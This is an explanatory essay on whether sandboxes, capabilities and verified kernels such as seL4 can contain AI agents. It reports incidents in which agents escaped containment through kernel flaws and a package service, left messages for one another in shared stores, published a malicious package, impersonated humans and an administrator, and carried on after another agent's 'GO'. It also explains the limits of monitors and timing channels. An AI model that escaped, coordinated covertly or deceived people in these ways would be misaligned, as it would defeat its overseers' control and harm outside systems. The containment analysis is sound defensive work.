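The evaluation was also an extreme case. OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In a later test, the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products made attempts to break into infrastructure up to 100 times rarer or more. These measures reduce how often an agent tests a barrier without making the barrier stronger.

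OpenAI removed the package service from its research environment and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the main model involved. High-risk code written by models must now run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services. It monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

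Researchers quoted in the Axios article *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI advises organisations never to assume that any single control is fully robust.

### Useful authority can do harm

Even if every barrier holds, operators must give an agent enough access to do its job. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that a year earlier the company would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine, and Anthropic's developers were more productive for it. Anthropic distinguishes the likelihood of a failure, which training and safeguards have reduced, from the possible damage, which grows as agents gain skill and access. It adds that the benefits lost by not using agents are now large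 enough to favour adoption, provided developers can make the products safe. Sceptics would expect the same pressure to lead operators to loosen any limit that hinders an agent's work.

A permission can also be narrow in the wrong respect. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, discusses an agent whose permission limited which part of a gym's booking system it could call but not whose reservation it could change.

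Data can also leak through destinations that the limits permit. Willison notes that Anthropic's account of its sandboxes describes a risk the company had missed, that data could leave through its own file service. The maintenance site has a similar risk because the agent has to send text to the model provider, and that text could contain anything the agent has read.

Lemmer-Webber (2026), a sceptic from the object-capability community, accepts in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* that sandboxes and capabilities help, but only partly. Lemmer-Webber calls agents "confused deputy machines", which mix together whatever authority people give them. A language model with ten tools can confuse ten sources of authority, compared with two for Hardy's compiler.

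### Trusted programs act on what the agent writes

An agent is of little use if its work never leaves its compartment, so the boundary usually has to let something out. People then install the agent's code, open its files or believe its messages.

Willison recounts that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had attacked real systems. In one of them, Claude published a malicious package in a public index of Python software. Automated scanners had the package removed within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. A security company that installs packages to check them for malware lost credentials by running it.

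The intrusion at Hugging Face was similar. The company's servers processed datasets that agents had published, and flaws in that processing gave the agents control. Inside OpenAI, an agent caused the package service to store altered software under a trusted name, so a later request for the trusted version could have returned the altered one. OpenAI found no evidence that anything had run it.

An agent can also wrongly trust another agent. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent stopped because it thought the action might be unauthorised. According to OpenAI, it carried on after another agent posted "GO". Some agents read the same messages and refused to take part, but an attack may need only one agent to comply.

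Agents can also deceive the people who read their output. Moody, writing for Techdirt in September, describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents invented human identities and used them to deceive people. In another incident, OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and made some of their edits under a name that imitated an administrator's.

### Green's account and the defenders' reply

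Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up the dispute on 30 September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He says he is mostly trying to referee other people's arguments, and his account contains evidence for both sides. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the only route out that OpenAI allowed them. But OpenAI's staff did nothing about the messages in May, and in July they rebuilt the package service without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Green mentions comparable incidents at Anthropic and Google, and says agents were still getting out in late September, when OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot.

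Green's most important point is that agents can influence each other even when each is isolated in its own sandbox. In OpenAI's tests, agents left instructions in a shared store, and those instructions changed what other agents did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green calls this "the two halves of a worm": a message that takes over an agent, and an agent that carries the message to the next one. The same could happen among personal agents, or through email or shared documents instead of the package service. Researchers at OpenAI have shown that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, though Green had not seen this happen outside a laboratory. Isolating each agent more strongly would not help if the message travels through a channel that both agents are supposed to use.

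Defenders of external limits reply that the barriers that failed were large, had not been proved correct and were sometimes badly run. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist whom Willison quotes, thought that an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way with suitable software around it. He thought the incident surprised people only because they had assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. Ptacek wrote this on 22 July, five weeks before OpenAI published the details. The number of previously unknown flaws in the technical report suggests that he underrated the agents. In *ai safety vs security*, Alderson had expected ordinary users to configure sandboxes poorly, but was surprised that leading laboratories did so too. He suspects that the problem reflects their approach to security.

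The August virtual-machine test also gives the defenders some support. A passage reproduced in the comments on Schneier's post describes a run against Firecracker, a virtual-machine system built to expose as little code as possible to attack. The agent crashed the machine through flaws in the Linux kernel but did not escape, though the tester thought it might have with more time. Firecracker has no proof comparable to seL4's, so the result is better evidence for exposing little code than for proof. It is also a single result, and for an actuator a crash can be as serious as an escape.

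There is less evidence about proved code. The flaws that Anthropic reported in seL4 contradicted none of its theorems, as defenders of these limits would predict. But finding flaws in source code is a different test from having a large group of agents attack a running system for weeks. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has called for contained systems with "limits we can test". Testing a proved limit would mainly mean testing the assumptions behind the proof, including those about hardware and timing.

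### Which designs would have changed the outcome

Whether the defenders are right depends on the kind of failure. The judgements in this table are inferred from how each design works, not from test results.

| Failure | Proved kernel | Narrow capabilities | Verified gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over a machine through its kernel | Probably prevents it | Little effect | Little effect |
| Agents reach the internet through a flaw in a permitted service | Little effect alone | Help if the service is not the only thing enforcing them | Probably prevents it if no other route exists |
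| Agents exchange messages through a shared service | Little effect if the service stays shared | Prevent the messages that rely on needless write access | Reduces it |
| An agent misuses authority it needs | Little effect | Limit the damage | Limits the damage if the policy covers the case |
| Trusted programs act on what an agent wrote | Limits the damage to one compartment | Limit what the trusted program can lose | Little effect after publication |
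| An operator leaves a route open by mistake | Little effect | Make the mistake easier to see | Little effect |

A verified kernel would have made the largest difference on 19 July. The agents used a flaw in Linux to move from a container to the machine beneath it, which was possible because containers share the machine's Linux kernel. On seL4, each Linux system would have had its own compartment, and a flaw in Linux would have given the agents control of only that compartment. OpenAI could not simply have switched to seL4, because seL4's proofs cover only one processor core per kernel and a research cluster has a great many. Installing the available patch would have blocked that flaw with far less effort, but it would not have protected against other flaws in Linux.

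The same kernel would probably not have stopped the agents from reaching the internet. OpenAI intended the sandboxes to communicate with the package service, and the service with the internet, so a separation kernel would have provided exactly those two channels. Its theorems would have remained true while the agents misused the service to relay their requests.

A small verified gate in front of the package service looks more promising. It could have accepted only the name and version of an approved package and returned a copy from a local store with no internet connection. Flaws elsewhere in the package service would then have been much harder to reach, because only short, well-formed requests could get through. The gate is well suited to verification because the action it permits is narrow. But it could do little about the programs that agents ran inside their sandboxes, and no checker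 can decide in every case whether a program will do harm. OpenAI removed the service altogether, which is more certain but means researchers have to supply packages some other way.

Narrow capabilities would have prevented the first exchange of messages. According to OpenAI, the agents needed no software flaw for it, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential that let them write files. They were supposed to be installing packages, so a read-only reference would have been enough. The later messages are a harder case, because the agents still found a way to leave them after OpenAI withdrew the shared credential in early July. The service did not require a credential for every kind of change, so in Anderson's terms, the system did not always invoke the check.

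Capabilities and gates can only reduce the possible loss from authority that the agent needs. A booking agent that held a reference to one customer's reservation could not change anybody else's, but it could still cancel that one for no reason. The maintenance agent's purse limits a day's loss to 5,000 euros. An agent that repairs an internal service may need the power to stop it, in which case no narrower permission will do. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends credentials limited to a single operation, write access that operators can revoke, and checks on sequences of actions as well as single ones, because thousands of plausible steps can hide a departure from the task. Docker sells software for isolating programs, but the advice applies to other companies' products too. The sceptics are largely right on this point, and in practice the owner has to decide how large a loss is acceptable.

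How much damage a trusted program can do depends mostly on the program that trusts it. At Hugging Face, agents used credentials found on the first servers to reach several other clusters. If each server had held a reference only to the dataset it was processing, an intruder would have found little else to use. The altered software inside OpenAI illustrates the same problem as Hardy's billing file. A request by name returns whatever is stored under that name. A reference tied to the exact contents, for instance through a cryptographic fingerprint, would have exposed the change. Neither measure protects against persuasive text. A gate can check that a message goes to an approved recipient, but not how another model or a person will react to it.

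Anthropic's three incidents are a different kind of failure. The evaluation's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner had left the connection open. A verified kernel or gate would have prevented this only if someone had configured it to block the internet. In a capability system, a diagram of the references would have shown the open connection, but someone would still have had to compare the diagram with the instructions to notice the mistake.

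## What the proofs assume about the rest of the system

Defenders of external limits say that proved code would hold where OpenAI's sandboxes failed. A capable attacker would then look for whatever the proof leaves out. seL4's theorems concern a mathematical model of a computer, and the model omits some of the kernel's own code, most of the hardware's inner workings and all measurement of time. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these omissions. The Foundation considers the list an advantage because people can examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code.

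The list of assumptions is complete for the kernel's C code. According to *Which code is verified?*, a post on the seL4 forum, every C function in a verified configuration has a proof, has an explicit assumption, or is never called by the kernel. The list is also shorter than it was in 2009, when Klein and colleagues still had to assume that the compiler was correct.

| The proofs assume that | If this is false | Status in December 2026 |
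|---|---|---|
| the hardware behaves as modelled | isolation can fail although the code is correct | no general guarantee for commercial chips |
| assembly code and cache handling are correct | the kernel can crash or mix up programs' data | manual review only; July release fixed several faults |
| boot code leaves the kernel in a valid state | the theorems never start to apply | no proof of the current version |
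| devices do not overwrite memory | a device can alter the kernel | work on a model of the restricting hardware continues |
| each kernel runs on one core | calls from different cores can interfere | proof for several cores due in 2028 |
| the kernel does not use time budgets | no theorem covers the code that manages them | functional correctness proved on RISC-V, Arm in progress |
| information travels only through modelled channels | secrets can leak through timing | proof in progress |

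### Assembly, boot code and firmware

On Arm, seL4 contains about 340 lines of assembly, mostly for kernel entry and exit and direct hardware access. The developers have reviewed these lines thoroughly by hand, but the seL4 Foundation's July 2026 release notes show that faults survived for years in code the proofs assume is correct. One fault allowed a program to crash the whole machine on 32-bit Arm. It affected every earlier version, including verified configurations. Causing the crash required authority that systems built with seL4's two standard toolkits do not give their components, but a component with untyped memory could obtain it. Another fault, present on 64-bit Arm since 2018, could corrupt a register value that belonged to a different guest operating system.

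The proofs also assume that the verification team identified every condition needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs. The team worked out these conditions by hand and proved that the kernel meets them, but Isabelle cannot check that the list is complete.

Boot code accounts for about another 1,200 lines. It puts the kernel into its initial state, and the theorems apply only if that state is valid. The team proved that an earlier version of this code met a precise specification, but the current version has no such proof. At the 2026 seL4 summit, Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality, a company building a cloud platform on seL4, proposed moving decisions about memory and other resources out of the kernel's boot code and into a separate program that runs first. That program would still have to be trusted, but according to his abstract, published by the seL4 Foundation, the change would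 make it easier to specify the initial state the kernel requires.

Firmware runs even earlier. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project on which most server firmware is based. Anthropic found the flaw with an unreleased model and helped to fix it, but the fix could take months to reach machines in use. A kernel cannot protect itself from firmware that an attacker controls, because the firmware could load an altered kernel. One remedy is to use less firmware. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, has replaced EDK II with a minimal loader in the virtual machines where it runs seL4.

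### The processor

The chain of proofs ends at a formal description of the processor's instructions, and nobody guarantees that a given chip follows it. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if the hardware is buggy or somebody makes it misbehave. An agent in a compartment cannot create the physical conditions for faults caused by radiation or overclocking, but software alone can cause some faults. In Rowhammer, for example, heavy use of some memory cells changes the contents of others nearby.

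Flaws in processor designs have also exposed data. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) added defences for x86 processors against Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that let a program learn data it had no permission to read. The proofs could not have revealed either flaw, because their model of a processor leaves out the circuits responsible.

The proofs also apply only when each kernel runs on a single core. When several cores share a kernel, two programs can call it at once, and the theorems do not cover how those calls might interleave. seL4 has a configuration for this, in which a lock lets only one core into the kernel at a time, but nobody has verified it. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) lists a fix for a crash in a multicore configuration that supports virtual machines.

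The developers are instead verifying a "multikernel", in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028. Performance is another reason for the change. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW reported at the summit that the lock can add around 50% to the time critical kernel operations take.

The real-time variant, which gives each task a time budget, is further along. In March 2026 Heiser expected its verification to finish in 2027, and the roadmap listed the third quarter of that year, but Proofcraft's June proof already covers RISC-V. Work on that proof and the one for 64-bit Arm uncovered some of the faults that the July release fixed, so the variant's users had been running faulty code.

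The June proof does not cover integrity or confidentiality, so the owner of the maintenance site has to choose between two platforms. On RISC-V, the vehicle service could have a time budget that the kernel provably manages as specified. The owner could instead use 64-bit Arm and have all the security theorems, but the service would then get fixed turns rather than a budget.

### Devices, drivers and guest systems

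Many devices, including most network cards, read and write memory without involving the processor. Page tables keep programs apart but do not restrict these devices, so the proofs have to assume that no device overwrites the kernel. At the maintenance site, an attacker who took over the network service might be able to use the network card to change memory anywhere in the machine. The separation between compartments would then fail even though the kernel's C code was correct.

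The usual defence is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware that restricts each device's memory accesses as page tables restrict a program's. LionsOS, the UNSW group's operating system, relies on one when it runs an unmodified Linux driver in a virtual machine. Heiser accepts that such a driver brings a large amount of trusted code with it and should not operate a safety-critical device, but the IOMMU prevents it from compromising the rest of the system. This protection is probably strong in practice, but the theorems do not yet cover it because the verified Arm and x86 configurations have left out the kernel's IOMMU support. Heiser told the summit that his group is working on a clean model for it.

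The other defence is to verify the driver, which is more realistic when the driver is small. An Ethernet driver in LionsOS has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same controller has 4,775. At the summit, Michal Podhradsky of Galois, a formal methods company, reported verifying an existing Ethernet driver for a deployed system. His team had to reconstruct a model of the device from its datasheet and replace seL4's system calls with stand-ins that had only minimal specifications.

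Both steps add assumptions. Liam Murphy of UNSW warned that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, so he derives the specification from the hardware's design files. He can do this because his group's chip is open source, but most buyers of commercial hardware never see such files.

Drivers can also cause harm without direct memory access. On some processors, a program that writes to a read-only device register can halt the whole system. The vehicle service writes to the motor controller's registers, so it needs either a verified driver or a small verified component that checks each write.

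The agent's own Linux system would run in a virtual machine managed by a small program called a virtual machine monitor. Heiser says that the monitor cannot break isolation, so it is not part of the trusted computing base. On x86 this was untrue until July 2026, because in an unverified configuration a malicious monitor and a malicious guest acting together could run their own code inside the kernel. The flaw had been there for three major versions. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) had already fixed a crash in x86 virtualisation that dated back to version 4.0.0. An owner who installs seL4 on an ordinary x86 server to run virtual machines gets a small, carefully written kernel that the proofs do not cover.

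### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that someone else wrote, and who wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its author. A system can stop the program from writing files or sending messages, but the program may also hide information in legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. It can also use what Lampson called a covert channel, which is something that nobody designed to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is.

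An agent that handles confidential material is in the same position as the service program. The agent's author may mean no harm, but anyone who plants text in a work order can try to direct the agent.

seL4's confidentiality theorem rules out covert channels that use the kernel's stored data, such as the one that Murray and colleagues found in the deletion of capabilities. It does not rule out channels that use time. Let *T*(*s*, *n*) and *T*(*t*, *n*) be the time that the first *n* steps take in the two runs that the theorem compares, from starting states *s* and *t*. The theorem doesn't mention *T*, so the following can both be true:

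- everything compartment *p* can read is identical in the two runs after *n* steps;
- *T*(*s*, *n*) = 3 milliseconds and *T*(*t*, *n*) = 5 milliseconds.

If *p* can measure time, it can tell the runs apart and so learn something about data it cannot read. Adding a clock to the model would not be enough, because the length of a step depends on caches and other internal circuits that the instruction descriptions omit by design. A program runs faster when its data is already in a cache, and slower if another program has pushed that data out. The Foundation acknowledges that its model does not capture every channel.

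Lampson thought that the supervisor should control what a confined program puts into covert channels, if necessary by slowing the program down.

### Time protection

Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues turned that idea into a mechanism for seL4 called time protection, which they published in 2019. Every part of the processor whose contents can affect timing must either be divided between compartments or be put into a fixed state before the next compartment runs. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains this principle and reports on the attempt to prove it.

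1. **Partition the large caches.** The kernel gives each compartment memory that uses a different region of the cache, so that one compartment cannot push out another's data.
2. **Flush everything inside the core.** The smallest caches, the branch predictor and the store of recent address translations are too small to divide, so the kernel resets them at every switch between compartments.
3. **Pad the switch.** A flush takes longer when there is more to clear, which would itself reveal something. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed. If a switch can take anything from 10 to 40 microseconds, for instance, the next compartment might always start after 50.

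The fixed time must be at least as long as the slowest possible switch, so the kernel's developers need a reliable upper limit on how long a switch can take. UNSW calculated such limits for an old Arm processor, but Arm stopped publishing how long instructions take. UNSW has recently repeated the analysis for open 64-bit RISC-V cores.

All this needs hardware support, which Ge found lacking in common processors. The x86 and Arm chips she tested had no instruction to flush many of their internal components, some of which could not be switched off either, so some timing channels were impossible to close. Sison and his colleagues want manufacturers to accept a new contract between hardware and software. It would require a way to flush all state inside a core, a way to wait until a predictable moment, and large caches that software can divide flexibly and flush one part at a time. Cheshire, a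 RISC-V design from ETH Zürich, now has all of these.

On older chips, a kernel can try to clear a cache in software by filling it with other data, but Sison's group found this infeasible to verify without knowing exactly how the cache chooses what to discard, and manufacturers are unlikely to reveal that.

Communication between compartments makes the problem harder. Suppose a payroll compartment may read site records from a shared page of memory but must send nothing back. Reading the page changes the cache, and the compartment that supplies the records can detect the change, so information flows back to it. To prevent this, the kernel has to flush the part of the cache that holds the shared page, which Cheshire allows.

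The group published a formal definition of time protection in 2023, but the proof was still incomplete in July 2026. The group was still proving, for the abstract specification, that the kernel accesses only a fixed set of memory addresses for each compartment, and it had begun to prove the same property for the C code. The proof for one-way channels was still to come. At the September summit, Sison reported that a new approach to the C code had removed the main reason the work kept breaking seL4's existing proofs.

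Even when the proof is finished, it will apply only to chips that satisfy the contract. It also won't rule out leaks through two-way channels, because a program that is allowed to answer a request can reveal information by how long it takes to answer. The payment service would have to keep its response time from depending on the bank credential.

### What verified programs need from the kernel

The proof of a payment service running on seL4 has to make assumptions about the kernel. For example, it assumes that when the service calls the kernel to get the next request, the request returned came through the stated channel and the service's memory arrangements are unchanged. Programmers write such an assumption as {*P*} *f* {*Q*}, which means that if *P* is true before call *f*, then *Q* is true when the call returns.

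According to Sison, nobody has proved these statements for seL4. The functional-correctness theorem establishes that the C code follows the abstract specification, but not that the specification behaves as the reference manual describes. Sison writes in his slides that "seL4 has not been proved functionally correct enough to verify its users". UNSW has verified the main loop of Microkit, one of seL4's standard toolkits, but only by assuming that the system calls behave as described.

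Calls that wait are the difficult case. If no request has arrived, the payment service (*A*) stops until another program (*B*) sends a signal, and the kernel may handle thousands of unrelated events before then. Sison's method divides the call into stages.

1. *A* makes the call while *P* is true. The kernel suspends *A*, and a condition *R* now describes the part of the kernel's state that concerns *A*.
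2. Other programs make calls, and devices send interrupts. The proof must show that none of these events disturbs *R*, or the condition that *B* needs in order to send its signal.
3. *B* sends the signal, the kernel wakes *A*, and *Q* is true.

Together these stages give {*P*} *f* {*Q*} for the whole call. Capabilities make the middle stage easier, because in a properly configured system no other program holds the authority to change most of what *R* describes. As far as Sison knows, no earlier kernel verification had covered a call that waits for another program. In July, his group had almost finished the proofs for a few cases.

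Until then, the verification of a gate on seL4 depends on two proofs and an assumption that connects them. The assumption is probably true, since programs have depended on these calls for years, but it matters because the agent's requests reach the gate through them.

### Errors that a proof preserves

A correct kernel enforces whatever its specification and configuration contain, including mistakes. Heiser points out that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect, because their expectations are informal. Verifiers can only state particular properties and prove those.

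For example, the kernel's code had already been proved functionally correct when the leak through deleted capabilities was found, so the specification must have allowed the leak too. Trying to prove a property that nobody has yet thought to state could expose another error of this kind.

Configuration errors are more likely, because every owner writes a new configuration. *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* notes that the security theorems depend on a correct configuration. The integrity theorem assumes that the policy *P* correctly bounds every compartment's authority. Suppose an engineer accidentally gives the agent's compartment write access to the memory that holds the payment service's running total. Any policy that meets the theorem's condition must then include this access. The theorem still holds, because the agent can change only what *P* allows, but that now includes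 resetting the total to zero.

Tools can compare a configuration with a simpler description of what the owner wants. Proofcraft has also started a proof about system initialisation, the step that sets up the compartments, on 64-bit Arm. But a person still has to decide which compartments should be able to reach the motors.

### Forbidden actions and leaked secrets

An owner who mainly wants to restrict an agent's actions can accept some gaps that would worry an owner with secrets to protect. The Foundation states that its assumption about information channels affects only the confidentiality theorem. Whatever an agent learns through timing, it still cannot write to another compartment's memory or command the motor controller. seL4's capabilities are not secrets, so a program cannot gain one by learning about it.

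Anyone who knows a password can use it. If the agent learned the bank credential through a timing channel, it could include the credential in its traffic to the model provider, and an accomplice who obtained it could make payments from another computer. Those payments would not pass through the gate, so the leak would break effect exclusivity. Even a slow channel would be enough. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key takes just over four minutes to leak, while a terabyte of model weights takes about 250,000 years. Timing channels therefore matter most for small secrets that confer authority. The owner could run the payment service on a separate small computer, which shares no caches with the agent, or ask the bank for a credential that works only from one machine.

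An untrusted program can also make a trusted one miss a deadline. Heiser (2022), in *seL4 Research Update*, classes this delay as a violation of integrity and distinguishes it from a leak, in which a trusted program's activity reveals something to an untrusted one. The vehicle service's fence check is open to such delays, and the defence is time budgets or fixed turns, not time protection.

The other gaps can all lead directly to forbidden actions, but some are easier for an agent to reach than others. The agent's software constantly enters the kernel and sends data to drivers, so it can reach faults in the assembly code and in devices' memory access from the start. The boot code finishes before the agent runs, so an attacker would first need a way to alter the firmware or the stored copy of the kernel. For the maintenance site, having a second person review the configuration, using a board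 with an IOMMU and updating the kernel promptly would probably prevent more forbidden payments and journeys than a finished proof of time protection.

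## Which limits can be stated and enforced

Even if every assumption behind the proofs held, the owner of the maintenance site would still have to state each limit in a form software can check. A daily spending cap is easy to state. "Reveal nothing about the tender" is harder, because no program that only monitors the agent's requests can enforce exactly that rule. "Pay only genuine invoices" depends on facts that never reach the boundary. Theoretical work since the 1970s explains most of these differences.

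### Whether a right can ever leak

An owner who gives an agent a right needs to know whether some series of permitted steps could give the agent, or anyone else, a right they should never have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) using the access matrix, a table of programs' rights over resources. In their model, a system changes its matrix only through a fixed list of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a few basic operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a program or resource. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read the file.

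A right leaks when a command enters it into a matrix cell that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands, of any length, can cause a leak. Ordinary sharing also counts as a leak, so Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting trusted programs from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. At the maintenance site, an engineer would delete the owner's program and then check whether the right to pay could ever appear in a new cell.

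Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof makes the matrix imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

1. Each tape cell becomes a program in the matrix, and each program owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
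2. If a cell contains the symbol *X*, its program holds a right named *X* over itself.
3. If the machine is in state *q* and is looking at a cell, that cell's program also holds a right named *q* over itself.
4. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. Take the rule "in state *q*, on reading *X*, write *Y*, move left and go to state *p*". Its command looks for a program that holds both *q* and *X* over itself, replaces them with *Y*, and gives the program on its left the right *p* over itself.
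5. When the machine moves past the last cell, a command creates a new program to represent the next one.

At most one command can apply at any moment, so the changes to the matrix match the machine's steps exactly. The right named after the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety would therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

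People can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to work on programming languages, where no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people routinely prove that a particular language's grammar is not. They conclude that verifiers "must consider restricted cases (or individual cases)".

In one restricted case they examined, each command can perform only one basic operation. An algorithm can then decide safety, but such a system cannot even create a file and record its owner in one command. The original analysis of this case's complexity assumed that deleting rights never helps to cause a leak. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that assumption faulty and supplied a corrected proof. In another case, commands cannot create anything, so the matrix has a fixed size and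 safety is decidable. Any general method probably takes exponential time, however, so the finite memory of real computers is little help in practice.

### What seL4 gains from fixed rules

Designers can also avoid the problem by fixing the commands themselves. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Their approach became known as the take-grant model. It draws programs and resources as points, and rights as labelled arrows between them. Only four rules can change the drawing:

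- **Take:** a program with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds.
- **Grant:** a program with the "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own.
- **Create:** a program can add a new point and receive rights over it.
- **Remove:** a program can delete rights it holds.

A designer cannot add commands that make arbitrary tests, and so cannot make the drawing simulate a computer. Existing rights spread only along arrows labelled "take" or "grant", so the algorithm essentially has to find which points those arrows connect.

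*Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel* (Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone) adapts the model to seL4, with a proof checked in Isabelle. It drops the take rule, because in seL4 only the sender's capabilities can authorise the transfer of a capability. It also requires a program to hold untyped memory before it can create anything. Two programs count as connected if a chain of capabilities with the Grant right links them, whichever way the capabilities point. The main result is that if two existing programs are not connected now, no sequence of kernel calls will ever let one give the other a capability.

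The direction of a Grant capability doesn't matter because a program can often reverse it. Suppose program A holds Grant capabilities for B and for itself. A can send B a copy of the latter, and B can then send capabilities to A. In some small systems no program can do this, so the method may report a leak that could never happen, but it never misses a possible one.

At the maintenance site, the configuration withholds the Grant right between compartments, so no chain connects the agent's compartment to the payment service. An engineer can therefore check the starting configuration once to cover everything the agent could later do with its capabilities. If commands were unrestricted, the engineer would need a new argument for each configuration and might not find one.

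Restricting transfers means that the payment service cannot give the agent a new seL4 capability while the system runs, because the channel would need the Grant right and the two compartments would then count as one. But some systems need a component that gives other components authority. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* discusses a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks. The device's "router manager" has access to both networks and rebuilds the connection each time the terminal changes networks. The theorem does not cover the manager's own actions, so somebody has to verify its code separately.

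The take-grant proof is about a model of seL4, and a contributor to the seL4 forum thread *Secure Access Controller Artifacts* confirms that the proof is not connected to the kernel's other proofs. The seL4 team twice tried to link the model to the kernel. Both attempts ran into trouble because one kernel call can involve several take-grant steps, and the conditions for a later step may fail partway through. The team instead compared the kernel with a fixed policy that sets an upper bound on everyone's authority, which led to the proof of authority confinement. That proof does apply to the C code.

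### What a monitor can enforce

A daily cap depends on the agent's earlier payments as well as its rights, so it needs a monitor with memory. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines mechanisms, including firewalls and reference monitors, that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. Such a mechanism can use only information about what has happened so far in the current run, not about later steps or other possible runs. Schneider showed that it can enforce a policy only under three conditions.

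1. The policy judges each run by itself. If Π is the set of a program's possible runs, the program satisfies the policy exactly when every run σ in Π passes some test *p*(σ).
2. Once a run has failed the test, no continuation can make it pass. The monitor cannot wait for a later step to repair the violation, because the program might stop before taking that step.
3. Every run that fails the test does so after a finite number of steps.

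Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they state that some bad event never happens. For the cap, the bad event is a payment that takes the day's total above 5,000 euros. The vehicle's fence is also a safety property, though a moving vehicle is harder to stop than a program.

"Pay every approved invoice eventually" fails the third condition, because at any moment the payment could still come. Adding a deadline of 30 days makes it a safety property, but a monitor that can only stop the agent still cannot enforce it, because the deadline can pass after the agent has stopped. Schneider makes this point about a policy that nobody should wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the wait is measured in program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce the policy by halting the program.

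A monitor that can act as well as block can enforce more rules. Theorists model such monitors as edit automata, which can suppress a requested action, hold it for later or insert an action of their own. Suppose the owner requires a ledger entry for every payment, and the agent usually requests the payment first. A run that ends after the payment breaks the rule, but adding the entry would satisfy it. This violates Schneider's second condition, so a monitor that can only stop the agent would have to forbid paying first. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent requests the entry, then release both. It could also meet the 30-day deadline by paying the approved invoice itself.

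Schneider wrote that replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one made no material difference, but later work proved that edit automata can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Acharya and Gupta propose using them for agents, so that the monitor can insert a request for the user's consent before a risky operation. Holding an action works only if the agent can continue without its result. If the monitor holds a payment until the agent writes the ledger entry, but the agent needs the bank's receipt number to write that entry, neither step can happen.

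### Why secrecy is harder

Suppose the site is preparing a tender, and the agent knows the highest price the owner will accept. The agent writes to a supplier and chooses a deadline for bids. The table shows two possible agents.

| Owner's highest price | Deadline set by a leaking agent | Deadline set by an honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 euros | Friday | Friday |
| 120,000 euros | Monday | Friday |

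A supplier who knows how the leaking agent chooses deadlines can infer the price from the deadline. A monitor that checks one run at a time cannot detect this leak. An honest agent that always chooses Friday could also produce the run with a price of 80,000 euros and a Friday deadline, and one that always chooses Monday could also produce the Monday run. A monitor that allows every honest agent's runs must therefore allow the leaking agent's runs too. The leak exists only in the difference between the runs, so a secrecy policy fails Schneider's first condition.

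Clarkson and Schneider (2010) called such policies hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs. Many secrecy policies require comparing only two runs at a time, so a verifier can treat two copies of a program as one larger program and prove that their visible outputs always match. seL4's confidentiality theorem also compares two runs. Proofs of this kind require the program's code or a model of it, and nobody can produce a comparable proof for a large language model.

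A monitor can still enforce a stricter policy that rules out the leak. Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". The maintenance agent's owner could narrow the rule to forbid only messages to suppliers, and only after the agent has read the tender. This would stop the leaking agent, but also keep the honest one from ordering a spare part. The rule also has to cover every way of sending a message, including any hidden deep in the system.

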